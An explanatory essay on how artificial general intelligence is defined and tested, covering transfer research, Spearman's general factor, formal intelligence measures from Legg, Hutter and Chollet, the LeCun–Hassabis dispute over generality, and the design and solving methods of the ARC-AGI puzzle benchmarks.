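# How artificial general intelligence is tested for transfer and versatility across domains

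## What do generality and transfer mean, and how can a test show them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI systems that can do many different kinds of intellectual task and learn new kinds. On most accounts, an AGI could handle roughly the range of jobs that a person can, whereas a spam filter does only one. Whether any existing system qualifies depends partly on the definition and partly on the test, and people disagree about both. Many of the tests borrow from psychology, where researchers have measured general mental ability for more than a century.

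Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could take over almost any work that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book put more weight on learning, describing AGI systems as able "to learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were created. This history comes from *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote.

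Testing for generality and transfer is hard because a high score has several possible explanations. The test-taker may have the ability, may have practised on very similar questions, or may remember the answers. Schools deal with this by setting a new exam each year. The problem is harder with AI systems because developers train them on enormous collections of text that may include old exams, worked solutions and discussions of the test itself.

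### Skill and generality

If a schoolchild beats everyone in the chess club, a teacher might reasonably guess that the child would also learn other difficult things quickly, because the child learned chess with the same mind used to learn everything else. A program that beats the child gives no reason for a similar guess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but neither the program nor its method was useful for much besides similar board games.

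In the 1970s the psychologist Allen Newell expected chess to involve planning, several kinds of learning and many other abilities, as it does in people. Engineers found a shortcut in brute-force search. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) attributes the intelligence in this case to the engineers and treats the program as only its product.

Chollet argues that developers can raise a program's skill at a task without making it more general, either by building in their own knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. He illustrates the second way with an imagined program that stores situations with the right action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With enough examples it could master any video game. Adding examples would keep raising its score but would not improve its ability to handle anything really new. A real case is OpenAI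 Five, which OpenAI trained on 45,000 years' worth of play at the video game Dota 2. It beat top players, but only in a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, ordinary players found strategies within days that beat it reliably.

Generality is the range of different tasks a system can do or learn to do, not how well it does any one of them. It comes in degrees. An image classifier that can tell new photographs of cats from new photographs of dogs handles a narrow kind of novelty, which Chollet calls local generalisation. Broad generalisation would let a household robot make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before, and in 2019 Chollet could name only living things as examples.

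The task also has to be new to the developers. An engineer who has seen one kind of IQ puzzle can work out the general solution and write it into a program, as a researcher did for geometric analogies in the 1960s. The program can then solve puzzles of that kind that it has never seen, but its correct answers are evidence only of the engineer's ability.

Human generality has limits too. People can easily find close to the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow, always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet concludes that "general" always means general over some range of tasks, and that the human range is the natural reference because it is the one people care about. Formal definitions of intelligence differ in how they weigh the range of tasks against efficiency and difficulty.

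### Transfer and versatility

Transfer is the effect of learning one task on learning or performing another. It can be harmful, as when habits from driving on one side of the road cause trouble in a country that drives on the other, but researchers are usually interested in helpful transfer. Transfer is near when the tasks are alike and far when they are not. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) give the example that getting better at geometry by studying algebra would be near transfer, while getting better at Chinese by studying algebra would be far transfer. The boundary is a matter of judgement, though they think most cases are easy to classify.

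Showing transfer requires an experiment in which one group trains on a first task, a control group does not, and both then take a second task. The choice of control group matters a great deal. Gobet and Sala combined the results of many such experiments on people, in which the training was in working memory, video games, music, chess or exercise games. Before corrections, the average far-transfer effect was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. The average fell to 0.00 when they kept only studies with an active control group (one that also did some activity, so that both groups might expect to improve) and corrected for positive results being published more often. The near-transfer effect remained after the same corrections.

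*When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a review of a century of research, sorts transfer along nine dimensions and calls a single effect size for far transfer misguided. It finds substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions and no tests under other important ones. A single average is still reasonable for the programmes Gobet and Sala pooled, because they found almost no variation among them beyond what chance would produce. Their average of zero is good evidence about brain training and music lessons, but much weaker evidence about whether, for example, several years of physics make someone a better engineer.

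Versatility is competence across many domains, whether or not it came from transfer. The two are easy to confuse in large language models. A model trained on large amounts of legal, medical and programming text may do well in all three fields, and its success in medicine may not depend on the legal text or the code. Another model might reach the same scores after training mostly on one field and applying what it learned to the others. Tests in these three fields would not distinguish the two models, but a test in a fourth field, absent from both models' training, might. Developers might also detect transfer by training two copies of a model, leaving one field out of one copy's training, and comparing the results.

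Chollet objects to benchmarks that bundle many tasks together because developers know the whole list in advance and can prepare for each task. In his view, a longer list is still a test of skills. His objection seems right about generality, but versatility is still worth having. Chollet grants that performance on a task is the proper measure when the user wants only that task done.

The psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed a related distinction in 1943, dividing general intelligence into fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, the use of knowledge and skill already acquired. A puzzle made of abstract shapes mainly tests fluid intelligence, while a vocabulary test mainly tests crystallised intelligence. A system with vast training but little ability to solve new problems would be an extreme case of crystallised intelligence. Chollet would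 leave crystallised abilities out of tests of machine generality because he considers them hardly distinguishable from skills and thinks a system that learns efficiently could acquire them anyway.

### The general factor

Another way to look for generality is to give many different tests to many test-takers and see whether the scores rise and fall together. The English psychologist Charles Spearman did this in *General Intelligence* in 1904, with boys at a preparatory school. He had their examination results in four subjects and a ranking of their musical ability. He also tested their hearing by sounding pairs of notes and having each boy write down which was higher. The table gives the correlations he observed. A correlation of 1 means two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

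| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| *Loading on one factor* | *0.96* | *0.88* | *0.80* | *0.75* | *0.67* | *0.65* |

Every correlation between the tests is positive, even the one between telling two notes apart and doing mathematics. Spearman took this as a sign of a single "General Intelligence", now called the general factor or *g*, that enters into all the tests. Later researchers have found the same pattern of positive correlations in many other sets of mental tests.

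The bottom row comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that explains correlations among many test scores by a few unobserved variables. In the simplest version, the analyst assumes that each score combines one unobserved variable shared by all the tests, called the general factor, with something specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with the general factor. If the assumption is right, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings. For classics and music the product is 0.96 × 0.65, or 0.62, and Spearman observed 0.63. For French and pitch it is 0.59 against an observed 0.65, so the fit is good but not perfect. Larger sets of tests fit less well, and psychologists later added broad abilities, such as fluid and crystallised intelligence, between the general factor and the individual tests.

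*g* describes differences among test-takers, so finding it requires testing a varied population, not a single person or AI model. It also summarizes correlations without explaining their cause. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, showed that the same correlations could arise without any general ability if each test drew on a large sample of small, independent mental processes and any two tests happened to share some of them. Chollet makes a similar point with physical fitness. Scores for sprinting, swimming and sit-ups would surely correlate across people and yield a general factor of fitness, but this would not imply that a fit person could cope with the surface of Venus.

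A general factor also does not imply transfer. Among the boys Spearman studied, those who did well in classics tended to do well in music. This correlation does not show that more Latin would have made any of them a better musician, and Gobet and Sala's results suggest that it would not.

### How much a share of the variance means

Researchers often report the strength of a general factor as a share of variance, the proportion of all the differences in scores that one variable accounts for. For human intelligence tests, it is usually 40 to 50 per cent. This figure is easy to misread because a large part of it can come from the number of tests alone.

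The arithmetic is simplest for the first principal component, a close relative of the first factor. It is the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from one test-taker to another, for weights of a fixed overall size. Put *k* tests on a common scale so that each has a variance of 1. The total variance is then *k*. Now weight all the tests equally. If the average correlation between pairs of tests is *r*, this plain sum has a variance of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. The first component is by definition the best weighting, so it does at least as well as equal weights, and its share of the total obeys

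share ≥ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

*Generic Features in the Spectral Decomposition of Correlation Matrices* (Stepanov, Herrmann and Guhr, 2021) proves this for any number of tests, and shows that the share equals the bound when all the correlations are equal and positive. Three tasks that correlate at 0.5 therefore give a first component with 67 per cent of the variance. With uncorrelated tasks, each component has 20 per cent if there are five tasks and 50 per cent if there are two. A reported share of 40 per cent would be fairly impressive if it came from ten tasks that correlate at 0.33, but would mean very little if it came from three tasks that correlate at 0.1. Spearman's six measures have an average correlation of 0.61, so their first component has at least 68 per cent of the variance.

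The share of variance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of tasks and whether the researchers computed a component or a factor. A component absorbs some of the variance peculiar to each test, including measurement error, while a factor is meant to capture only what the tests have in common, so the factor's share is usually lower. *Multifactorial structure of cognitive assessment tests in the UK Biobank*, an analysis of nine tests from a large British health study, reports 32 per cent for the first component and 24 per cent for the first factor. If the nine tests were unrelated, the first component would account for 11 per cent.

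Even a component that accounts for most of the variance in test scores may not be general. Suppose three of four tests rank people identically and the fourth ranks them in reverse. The average correlation is zero, yet a single component accounts for all of the variance, and whoever does best on the first three tests does worst on the fourth. The remedy is to check that all the correlations are positive. *g versus c*, which compares *g* with the c factor, its counterpart in the scores of groups, likewise treats a large share of variance for the first component as necessary but not sufficient for a valid general factor.

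### What a trustworthy test needs

A held-out test uses items that neither the system nor its developers had during training. Burnell and colleagues want these items kept private and an independent third party to audit the tasks and results. Withholding only the items is a weaker safeguard than withholding the whole type of task. Chollet objects that new levels of a familiar video game still test only local generalisation.

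Contamination is the presence of test items, or close relatives of them, in a system's training data. A contaminated test partly measures memory instead of ability. Public tests are especially prone to contamination because people copy and discuss them online. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues doubt that existing public benchmarks can reliably measure general abilities.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can lack it even if it is private, fresh and well run. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) questions whether abstract puzzles measure general intelligence, because a high score may show only an aptitude for that class of puzzle. Psychologists usually address such doubts by checking whether the score predicts performance at something else people value, such as school work.

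A human baseline is the human performance with which a system's score is compared. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI system. The measure matters as much as the sample. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test in which the player must figure out an unfamiliar environment, compares how many moves people and machines need the first time they encounter it, so a system that succeeds only after thousands of wasted moves does not count as matching a person.

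The harness is the software around a model during a test. It controls what information the model receives and retains, and which tools it can use. Burnell and colleagues compare it to giving someone a calculator, which raises their score but leaves it unclear whether they have become more intelligent. If the harness includes web search, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching. They still prefer to test the whole system, because that is what people will use and because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the parts around it. The resulting score measures the model and the harness together, and the same model can score higher or lower with a different harness.

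## What would a system have to do to count as general?

Defining a general system as one that does many different tasks well doesn't settle how much each task should count, or whether it matters how the system acquired its ability. Computer scientists have tried to settle both questions with formulas, but an enormous table of memorised answers can count as highly intelligent under one formula and barely intelligent under another.

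### Reward across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into a single phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that chooses actions, whether a program, a rat or a person, and the environment is whatever responds. The two take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent picks its next action in light of everything that has happened so far. Chess fits this scheme, with the position as the observation and a reward for winning, and so does almost any other task. The agent's score is

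Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* in a set *E*.

Here *π* is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. *E* contains every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in environment *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, but a long random string usually needs a program about as long as itself. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight.

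Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight and still give a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an IQ test. Under Legg and Hutter's weighting, agents that expect simple patterns do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

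To see how the weights work, suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A specialist gets full reward in the first and none in the others, while a generalist gets half the possible reward in each.

| Program length | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
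| *Weighted total* | | *0.5* | *0.4375* |

The specialist scores higher than the generalist. If it did well only in the 3-bit environment instead, its score would fall to 0.125, far below the generalist's 0.4375. So a specialist can lead only if its speciality is simple enough to carry a large share of the weight.

Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so mastering it adds very little to Deep Blue's score, and Deep Blue does badly at everything else. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude learner would score higher, even if it only kept a table of which actions had led to reward after which observations. Agents that remember more of the past or plan further ahead score higher still. The highest scorer is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. An agent with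 a high score is not necessarily the best at any particular task. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because Google's self-driving system starts out with knowledge about driving and AIXI does not.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language, which the theory calls the *reference machine*. Chess would be a short program in a language with a built-in chessboard. Mathematicians can usually ignore this, because switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates from one to the other. A difference of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a million bits. But in Legg and Hutter's formula the length is an exponent, so a difference of two bits changes a weight by a factor of four, which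 was enough to reverse the ranking in the toy case.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how much the score can depend on the choice of machine. They take the first action of AIXI as designed for one machine and define an environment that gives zero reward forever after that action and full reward forever after any other. They then choose a second machine on which this environment has a very short program and every other environment needs seven more bits than before, which cuts the weight of those other environments by a factor of 128. On the second machine, this AIXI scores close to 0, while an agent that opens with a different action scores close to 1. By a related construction, any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter call the measure, which Hutter helped to invent,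 "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter concede that such machines are unnatural, but nobody has managed to say what a natural machine is. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable answer. Requiring an easy translation to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still choose the standard. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and that may well be right in practice. But it is now much harder to keep their original hope for a scale that doesn't depend on anyone's view of which tasks matter.

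### From formula to test

Even with an agreed machine, nobody can calculate the score exactly. To know that a program is the shortest one for an environment, you would have to know what every shorter program does, and there is no general way to tell which of them will run forever. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their definition to the mathematical definition of randomness, since no finite set of checks can confirm that a sequence is random either. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter think the definition should be as clean as possible and that finding good tests is a separate job.

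Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, created test environments by stringing random symbols together into programs in BF, a tiny programming language. BF has eight symbols, and they added a ninth that produces random values. Any given short program turns up more often than any given long one, so the sampling itself gives simpler environments more weight. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps of computation in a turn, which removes programs that never stop but also some that are merely slow.

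Legg and Veness then tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 turns per environment, the agents ranked in the expected order. An agent that acted at random scored zero, one that ignored its observations did a little better, three versions of a standard learning algorithm followed, and a computable approximation to AIXI scored highest. On shorter runs the AIXI approximation lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. The results looked much the same when they changed the number of symbols in the reference machine's memory or swapped the order of observation and reward. This is only mild reassurance about the choice of reference machine, because these were small variations on the same machine.

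A bigger worry is that the environments may not resemble anything people would call a task. Legg and Veness looked through some of them and found the very short ones dull and many of those with 30 symbols incomprehensible. They also mention another group's experiment with small random environments, in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm. Legg and Hutter had wondered whether a person would outscore some machine learning algorithms on their measure, because much of the brain deals with information from the human senses. If people would not, the measure may be measuring something other than what most people mean by "general".

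### Efficiency in acquiring skill

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks within a chosen range. He chooses the human range of tasks and rejects the idea of one scale for all possible minds.

The formal version separates the system from what it produces. During training, the system meets examples of a task and writes a *skill program*, a frozen routine for that task. The evaluation then scores the skill program alone on new situations. With a neural network, the training procedure would be the system and the trained network would be the skill program. When the skill only has to reach a set threshold, a system's intelligence is the average, over all tasks in the range, of

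*ω* × *θ* × Σ Pr(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*),

where the sum runs over every course of training *C* that gets the system to the threshold.

Here *θ* is the threshold and *ω* is the value that the tester places on reaching it. Pr(*C*) is the probability of a course of training, so a system that reaches the threshold only some of the time gets a lower score. In the fraction, *GD*, the generalisation difficulty, is how much of the task's solution is missing both from the system at the start and from the simplest routine that handles the training examples. *P*, for priors, is how much of the solution the system contained before training. *E*, for experience, is how much relevant new information it received during training. All three are proportions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

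Suppose, to simplify, that the shortest solution is 100 bits long and that two systems reach the threshold. One starts with 10 relevant bits and receives 30 more in training, which leaves 60 to supply by generalising. Its fraction is 60/40, or 1.5. The other starts with 50 bits and also receives 30, which leaves 20, so its fraction is 20/80, or 0.25. A test of skill alone would rate them equal. The formula also penalises slow learners. If one system gets everything it needs from the first 10 steps of a course and another needs all 100, the last 90 steps count as experience only for the slower one.

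The shortest program that fits the training examples may fail on new ones. Suppose a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". The shortest program that fits is "true if above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and the right answer is "true", this program fails, while a longer one that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. Chollet concludes that a program needs extra length to be ready for future cases, which is in tension with Occam's razor.

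Generalisation difficulty defines the bottom of Chollet's scale of generalisation more exactly. The difficulty is zero when the simplest routine for the training examples already solves the test. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every position does not generalise at all, because it faces no uncertainty. Above this come local, broad and extreme generalisation. Chollet matches these to the layers that psychologists find in human ability, which are, from bottom to top, skill at single tasks, broad abilities and the general factor. A further level, universality, would mean competence at any task that could come up anywhere in the universe, but he does not think it a reasonable goal.

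Chollet's measure differs most from universal intelligence in how it scores a giant table of precomputed answers. Legg and Hutter say they would not care if a high-scoring agent turned out to be such a table. Leike and Hutter note that a program could get close to AIXI's score just by storing what AIXI would do in enough of its early turns. On Chollet's formula, the table contains the solutions from the start, so its priors are near 1, its generalisation difficulty is near 0, and its intelligence is close to zero. Legg and Hutter's answer is reasonable for a table that covers every environment, but a tester sees only a sample, and success on the sample is weak evidence of success elsewhere. Chollet's answer therefore seems more useful for testing.

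Nobody can calculate Chollet's score either. Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty all depend on the lengths of shortest programs, and the score is averaged over a range of tasks that may be infinite. For a large language model, a tester would also need to know how much of each solution was already in the training text. Testers can keep these quantities roughly under control by using new tasks, giving few examples and relying only on knowledge that people have from infancy, which is the idea behind Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. The weight *ω* remains a matter of choice, as Chollet acknowledges.

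One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficiency in acquiring skill, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Chollet would probably not object, since he offers his definition as useful for building tests, not as the only correct one.

### Generality apart from capability

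Universal intelligence and Chollet's measure each give a single number, so a brilliant specialist and a mediocre generalist can get the same score. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes two numbers instead. Capability reflects the difficulty of the tasks a system can solve, and generality reflects how evenly it solves tasks of similar difficulty. Unlike the general factor, both measures apply to a single person or program.

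Give each task a difficulty *h*, and let *ψ*(*h*) be the share of tasks at that difficulty that the system solves. Capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*.

Generality is 1/*S*, where *S* is the spread:

*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²), with *M* = ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h*.

*M* is larger when more of the successes come on hard tasks. For a given capability, *M* is smallest and the spread is zero when the system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. The table compares three imaginary systems on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

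| System | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| B | Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| C | Nothing up to 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

If the tasks are spread evenly across difficulty levels, all three systems solve half of them and have the same average score. System B might solve every algebra task and fail every geometry task. The generality measure can detect this without subject labels, because a system that neglects a subject fails even the easy tasks in that subject. To compare different tests, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also put generality on a scale from −1 to 1, where A gets 1, B gets 0 and C gets −1.

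Researchers tried this measure of generality on people, animals and machines. On a maze test, 496 people averaged 0.31, and about 13 per cent scored below zero because they tended to fail on the easier mazes. Capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. On a test of completing series of letters, 48 people averaged 0.45. Two simple programs that looked for arithmetic progressions did very well on the same test but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series of that type and missed easy ones of other types. Most of the ten rats in a test of memory for smells scored close to zero.

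"General" in these experiments only means general over mazes, letter series or smells. A broader claim would need a scale of difficulty that covers very different tasks, and the choice of scale affects the answer. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues changed how they measured difficulty, a different program came out as the most general of 419 that sort iris flowers by species. For the letter series, they used a measure that combines program length with running time. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, it can be computed, and it predicted fairly well what people found hard. It is not obvious how to measure difficulty for tasks such as drafting a will or mending a boiler.

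A system can also be perfectly general by this measure while having very little ability, for example if it can solve every trivial task and nothing else. A definition of AGI based on this measure would therefore have to set a minimum capability.

### No free lunch

All these measures assume that one system can be better than another over a wide range of tasks. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, can seem to rule this out. They show that any two algorithms do equally well on average if every possible problem has the same weight. Suppose a program has to guess the bit that follows 0, 0, 0. If every sequence is equally likely, half of those that start this way continue with 0 and half with 1, so both guesses are right equally often. The same holds after a million zeros, so earlier bits don't help predict the next one.

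Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because they do not weight all environments equally. Chollet makes a similar point about the real world, whose physical laws make some problems far more likely than others. The theorem therefore does not rule out a system that is better at nearly everything likely to come up, but it shows that a learner needs assumptions that suit its world. Chollet thinks people learn so well because of their inborn assumptions about things like objects and space, and that these assumptions also limit them. People are very good at navigation and shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do them in four.

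### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a webcast that Fast Company (2025) covered in December. He argued that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems that are beyond them.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". The Decoder reported that Hassabis agreed any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it is learning. But he said a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he counted human brains and large AI models as approximately such systems.

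In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author argue that it is far from obvious that brains are general, and that it would be irrelevant if they were. People have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The main example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best chess player in history but would lose to programs that are not particularly hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

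The ability to perform any computation in principle, given enough time and memory, seems to settle little about whether a system is general. The eight-symbol language that Legg and Veness used can express any computation, and so can an ordinary laptop, so this ability cannot be what separates people from Deep Blue. The word "general" is still useful for describing a large difference in range, since a person can learn to cook, drive and keep accounts, and Deep Blue could learn none of these. Fast Company notes that many researchers similarly object that people are generalists compared with a calculator, even if they are not the best at every task.

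Chollet agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is highly specialised but still calls it general, though only "in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, and make the same complaint about definitions that require a system to match a list of human mental abilities. Much of this disagreement is about vocabulary, as they anticipate, but they argue that vocabulary matters when it names the goal of a whole field. Researchers who think of humans as general may settle for imitating them and overlook useful things that no human can do.

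### Adaptability as the aim

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. A system would qualify if it could learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. Progress would be measured by how fast the system learns new skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialists to beat generalists, and cite the no-free-lunch theorems in support. Their argument is really about budgets, since it says that a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. This holds only if every task needs its own share. When tasks have structure in common, work on one can help with others. They accept that training on several tasks together can help in such cases, though it can also hurt when the tasks compete for a model's capacity. Their main example of a specialist is AlphaFold,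 DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and they think the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. They may be right, but that depends on how much the two tasks have in common, which the theorems don't establish.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject universal intelligence as a goal, arguing that no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. This is a good objection to making the maximum score a target, but a weaker one to using the formula as a measure, since a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top.

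Their own measure doesn't account for what a system already knows, which Chollet's formula was designed to do. A system that already knows most of a task will learn the rest quickly, so comparing learning speeds is informative only when systems start with similar knowledge. They also leave "useful" undefined. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible criteria, but different choices could rank the same systems differently. Their new goal is a system that could learn to outdo people at every human task, which would meet and go well beyond most definitions of AGI that require the ability to learn.

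## Can a machine work out the rule of a puzzle it has never seen?

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI grid puzzles to test intelligence as he defines it. He published the first set, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), in 2019. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, runs yearly competitions on the puzzles and tests commercial models. Language models did badly for years, but by late 2026 the best ones solved nearly all of both sets.

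### From examples to answer

Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second, choosing its size and the colour of every cell. Grids have at most 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. A single wrong cell makes an answer wrong, but the test-taker gets two attempts.

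The puzzle below is a made-up version of one that Beger, Yi and colleagues discuss in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). Each grid shows several coloured shapes, one above another, on a black background. The numbers give each shape's size in cells, from top to bottom.

| | Shapes in the first grid | Shapes in the second grid |
|---|---|---|
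| Example 1 | 2, 6, 2 | 6 |
| Example 2 | 3, 5, 4, 2 | 5, 4 |
| Example 3 | 4, 1, 3 | 1 |
| Test | 6, 2, 7, 3 | ? |

The rule is to remove the top and bottom shapes and leave everything else in place, so the answer grid contains only the 2-cell and 7-cell shapes.

To solve this puzzle, you need to see a patch of touching cells as one object and know what "top" and "bottom" mean. ARC puzzles require only this kind of *core knowledge*, which includes objects, counting, simple geometry such as symmetry, and the idea that things can have goals. Children typically have it before age four. The puzzles need no language or facts about the world, so people and machines should start with roughly the same relevant knowledge.

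ARC-AGI-1 had 800 public puzzles and 100 private ones for scoring competition entries. In 2024 the organisers added 100 semi-private puzzles for testing commercial models. These are unpublished, but they could leak because the organisers have to send them to the companies' servers. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private puzzles, as well as public ones. Competition entries run without internet access, which protects the private set much better.

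### Why the test needed a second version

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists several weaknesses of the original test. Many puzzles could be solved by brute force. The best entry in the 2020 competition solved only 20 per cent of the private set, but the entries between them solved 49 per cent, mostly by searching through huge numbers of possible programs. Four competitions also used the same 100 private puzzles, and entrants received about 10,000 scores on them. One score reveals very little, but a team that keeps whatever changes raise its score will gradually fit its system to those particular puzzles.

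ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but combines more rules in each puzzle. In one puzzle, the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and put each one into its matching hole. In others, each step depends on the result of the previous one, or a detail such as the colour of an outline decides which way the shapes should go. Some puzzles also define their own symbols. For example, a set of coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes acts as a key, and every other shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

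The foundation also tested people properly this time. It paid 407 members of the public, from many occupations, $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. They attempted a large pool of candidate puzzles and got 62 per cent of the test grids right, spending a median of 2.3 minutes on each. Their occupation, technical experience and mathematical background were not clearly related to how well they did.

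A puzzle counted as solvable by humans if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. The foundation's report that people could solve 100 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 therefore refers to the combined results of a panel of two to ten people per puzzle. On the selected puzzles, individual participants got 66 per cent of the test grids right, or 75 per cent when the results are grouped by puzzle. The foundation had dropped puzzles that hardly anyone solved, which raised these averages, and moved the easiest ones into the training set, which lowered them.

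An online study of ARC-AGI-1 found a similar gap between panels and individuals. *H-ARC* (2024) reports that for 98.8 per cent of the public puzzles, at least one of about ten people found the solution. Beger and colleagues put the average individual score on the public evaluation set at 64 per cent. So a model that scores 80 per cent on either test does better than a typical participant but still fails some puzzles that a few ordinary people can solve.

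### How machines find the rule

The winner of the 2020 competition treated each rule as a short computer program. The developer writes a library of simple operations, such as rotating a grid, picking out the largest shape or changing a colour. The system combines these operations into programs, runs each program on the example inputs, and keeps any that reproduce all the example outputs. It then runs a surviving program on the test grid. A library of 100 operations allows 10,000 programs of two steps but 100 million of four, so rules that need several steps are much harder to find.

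Modern versions use better search methods. The system in Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* looks for the program that describes the examples most compactly, and breeds new candidates from the best ones so far. It uses no neural network, and it solved 13.33 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 at $0.000035 per puzzle.

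Another method, test-time training, adjusts a neural network separately for each puzzle. The network first trains on many other puzzles. For each new puzzle, the system makes extra examples from the puzzle's own pairs, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours. The network trains briefly on these examples before answering. The adjusted network has the same role as the program in program search. This method produced the top scores in the 2024 and 2025 competitions. The 2025 winner, NVARC, also trained its network on large numbers of computer-generated puzzles.

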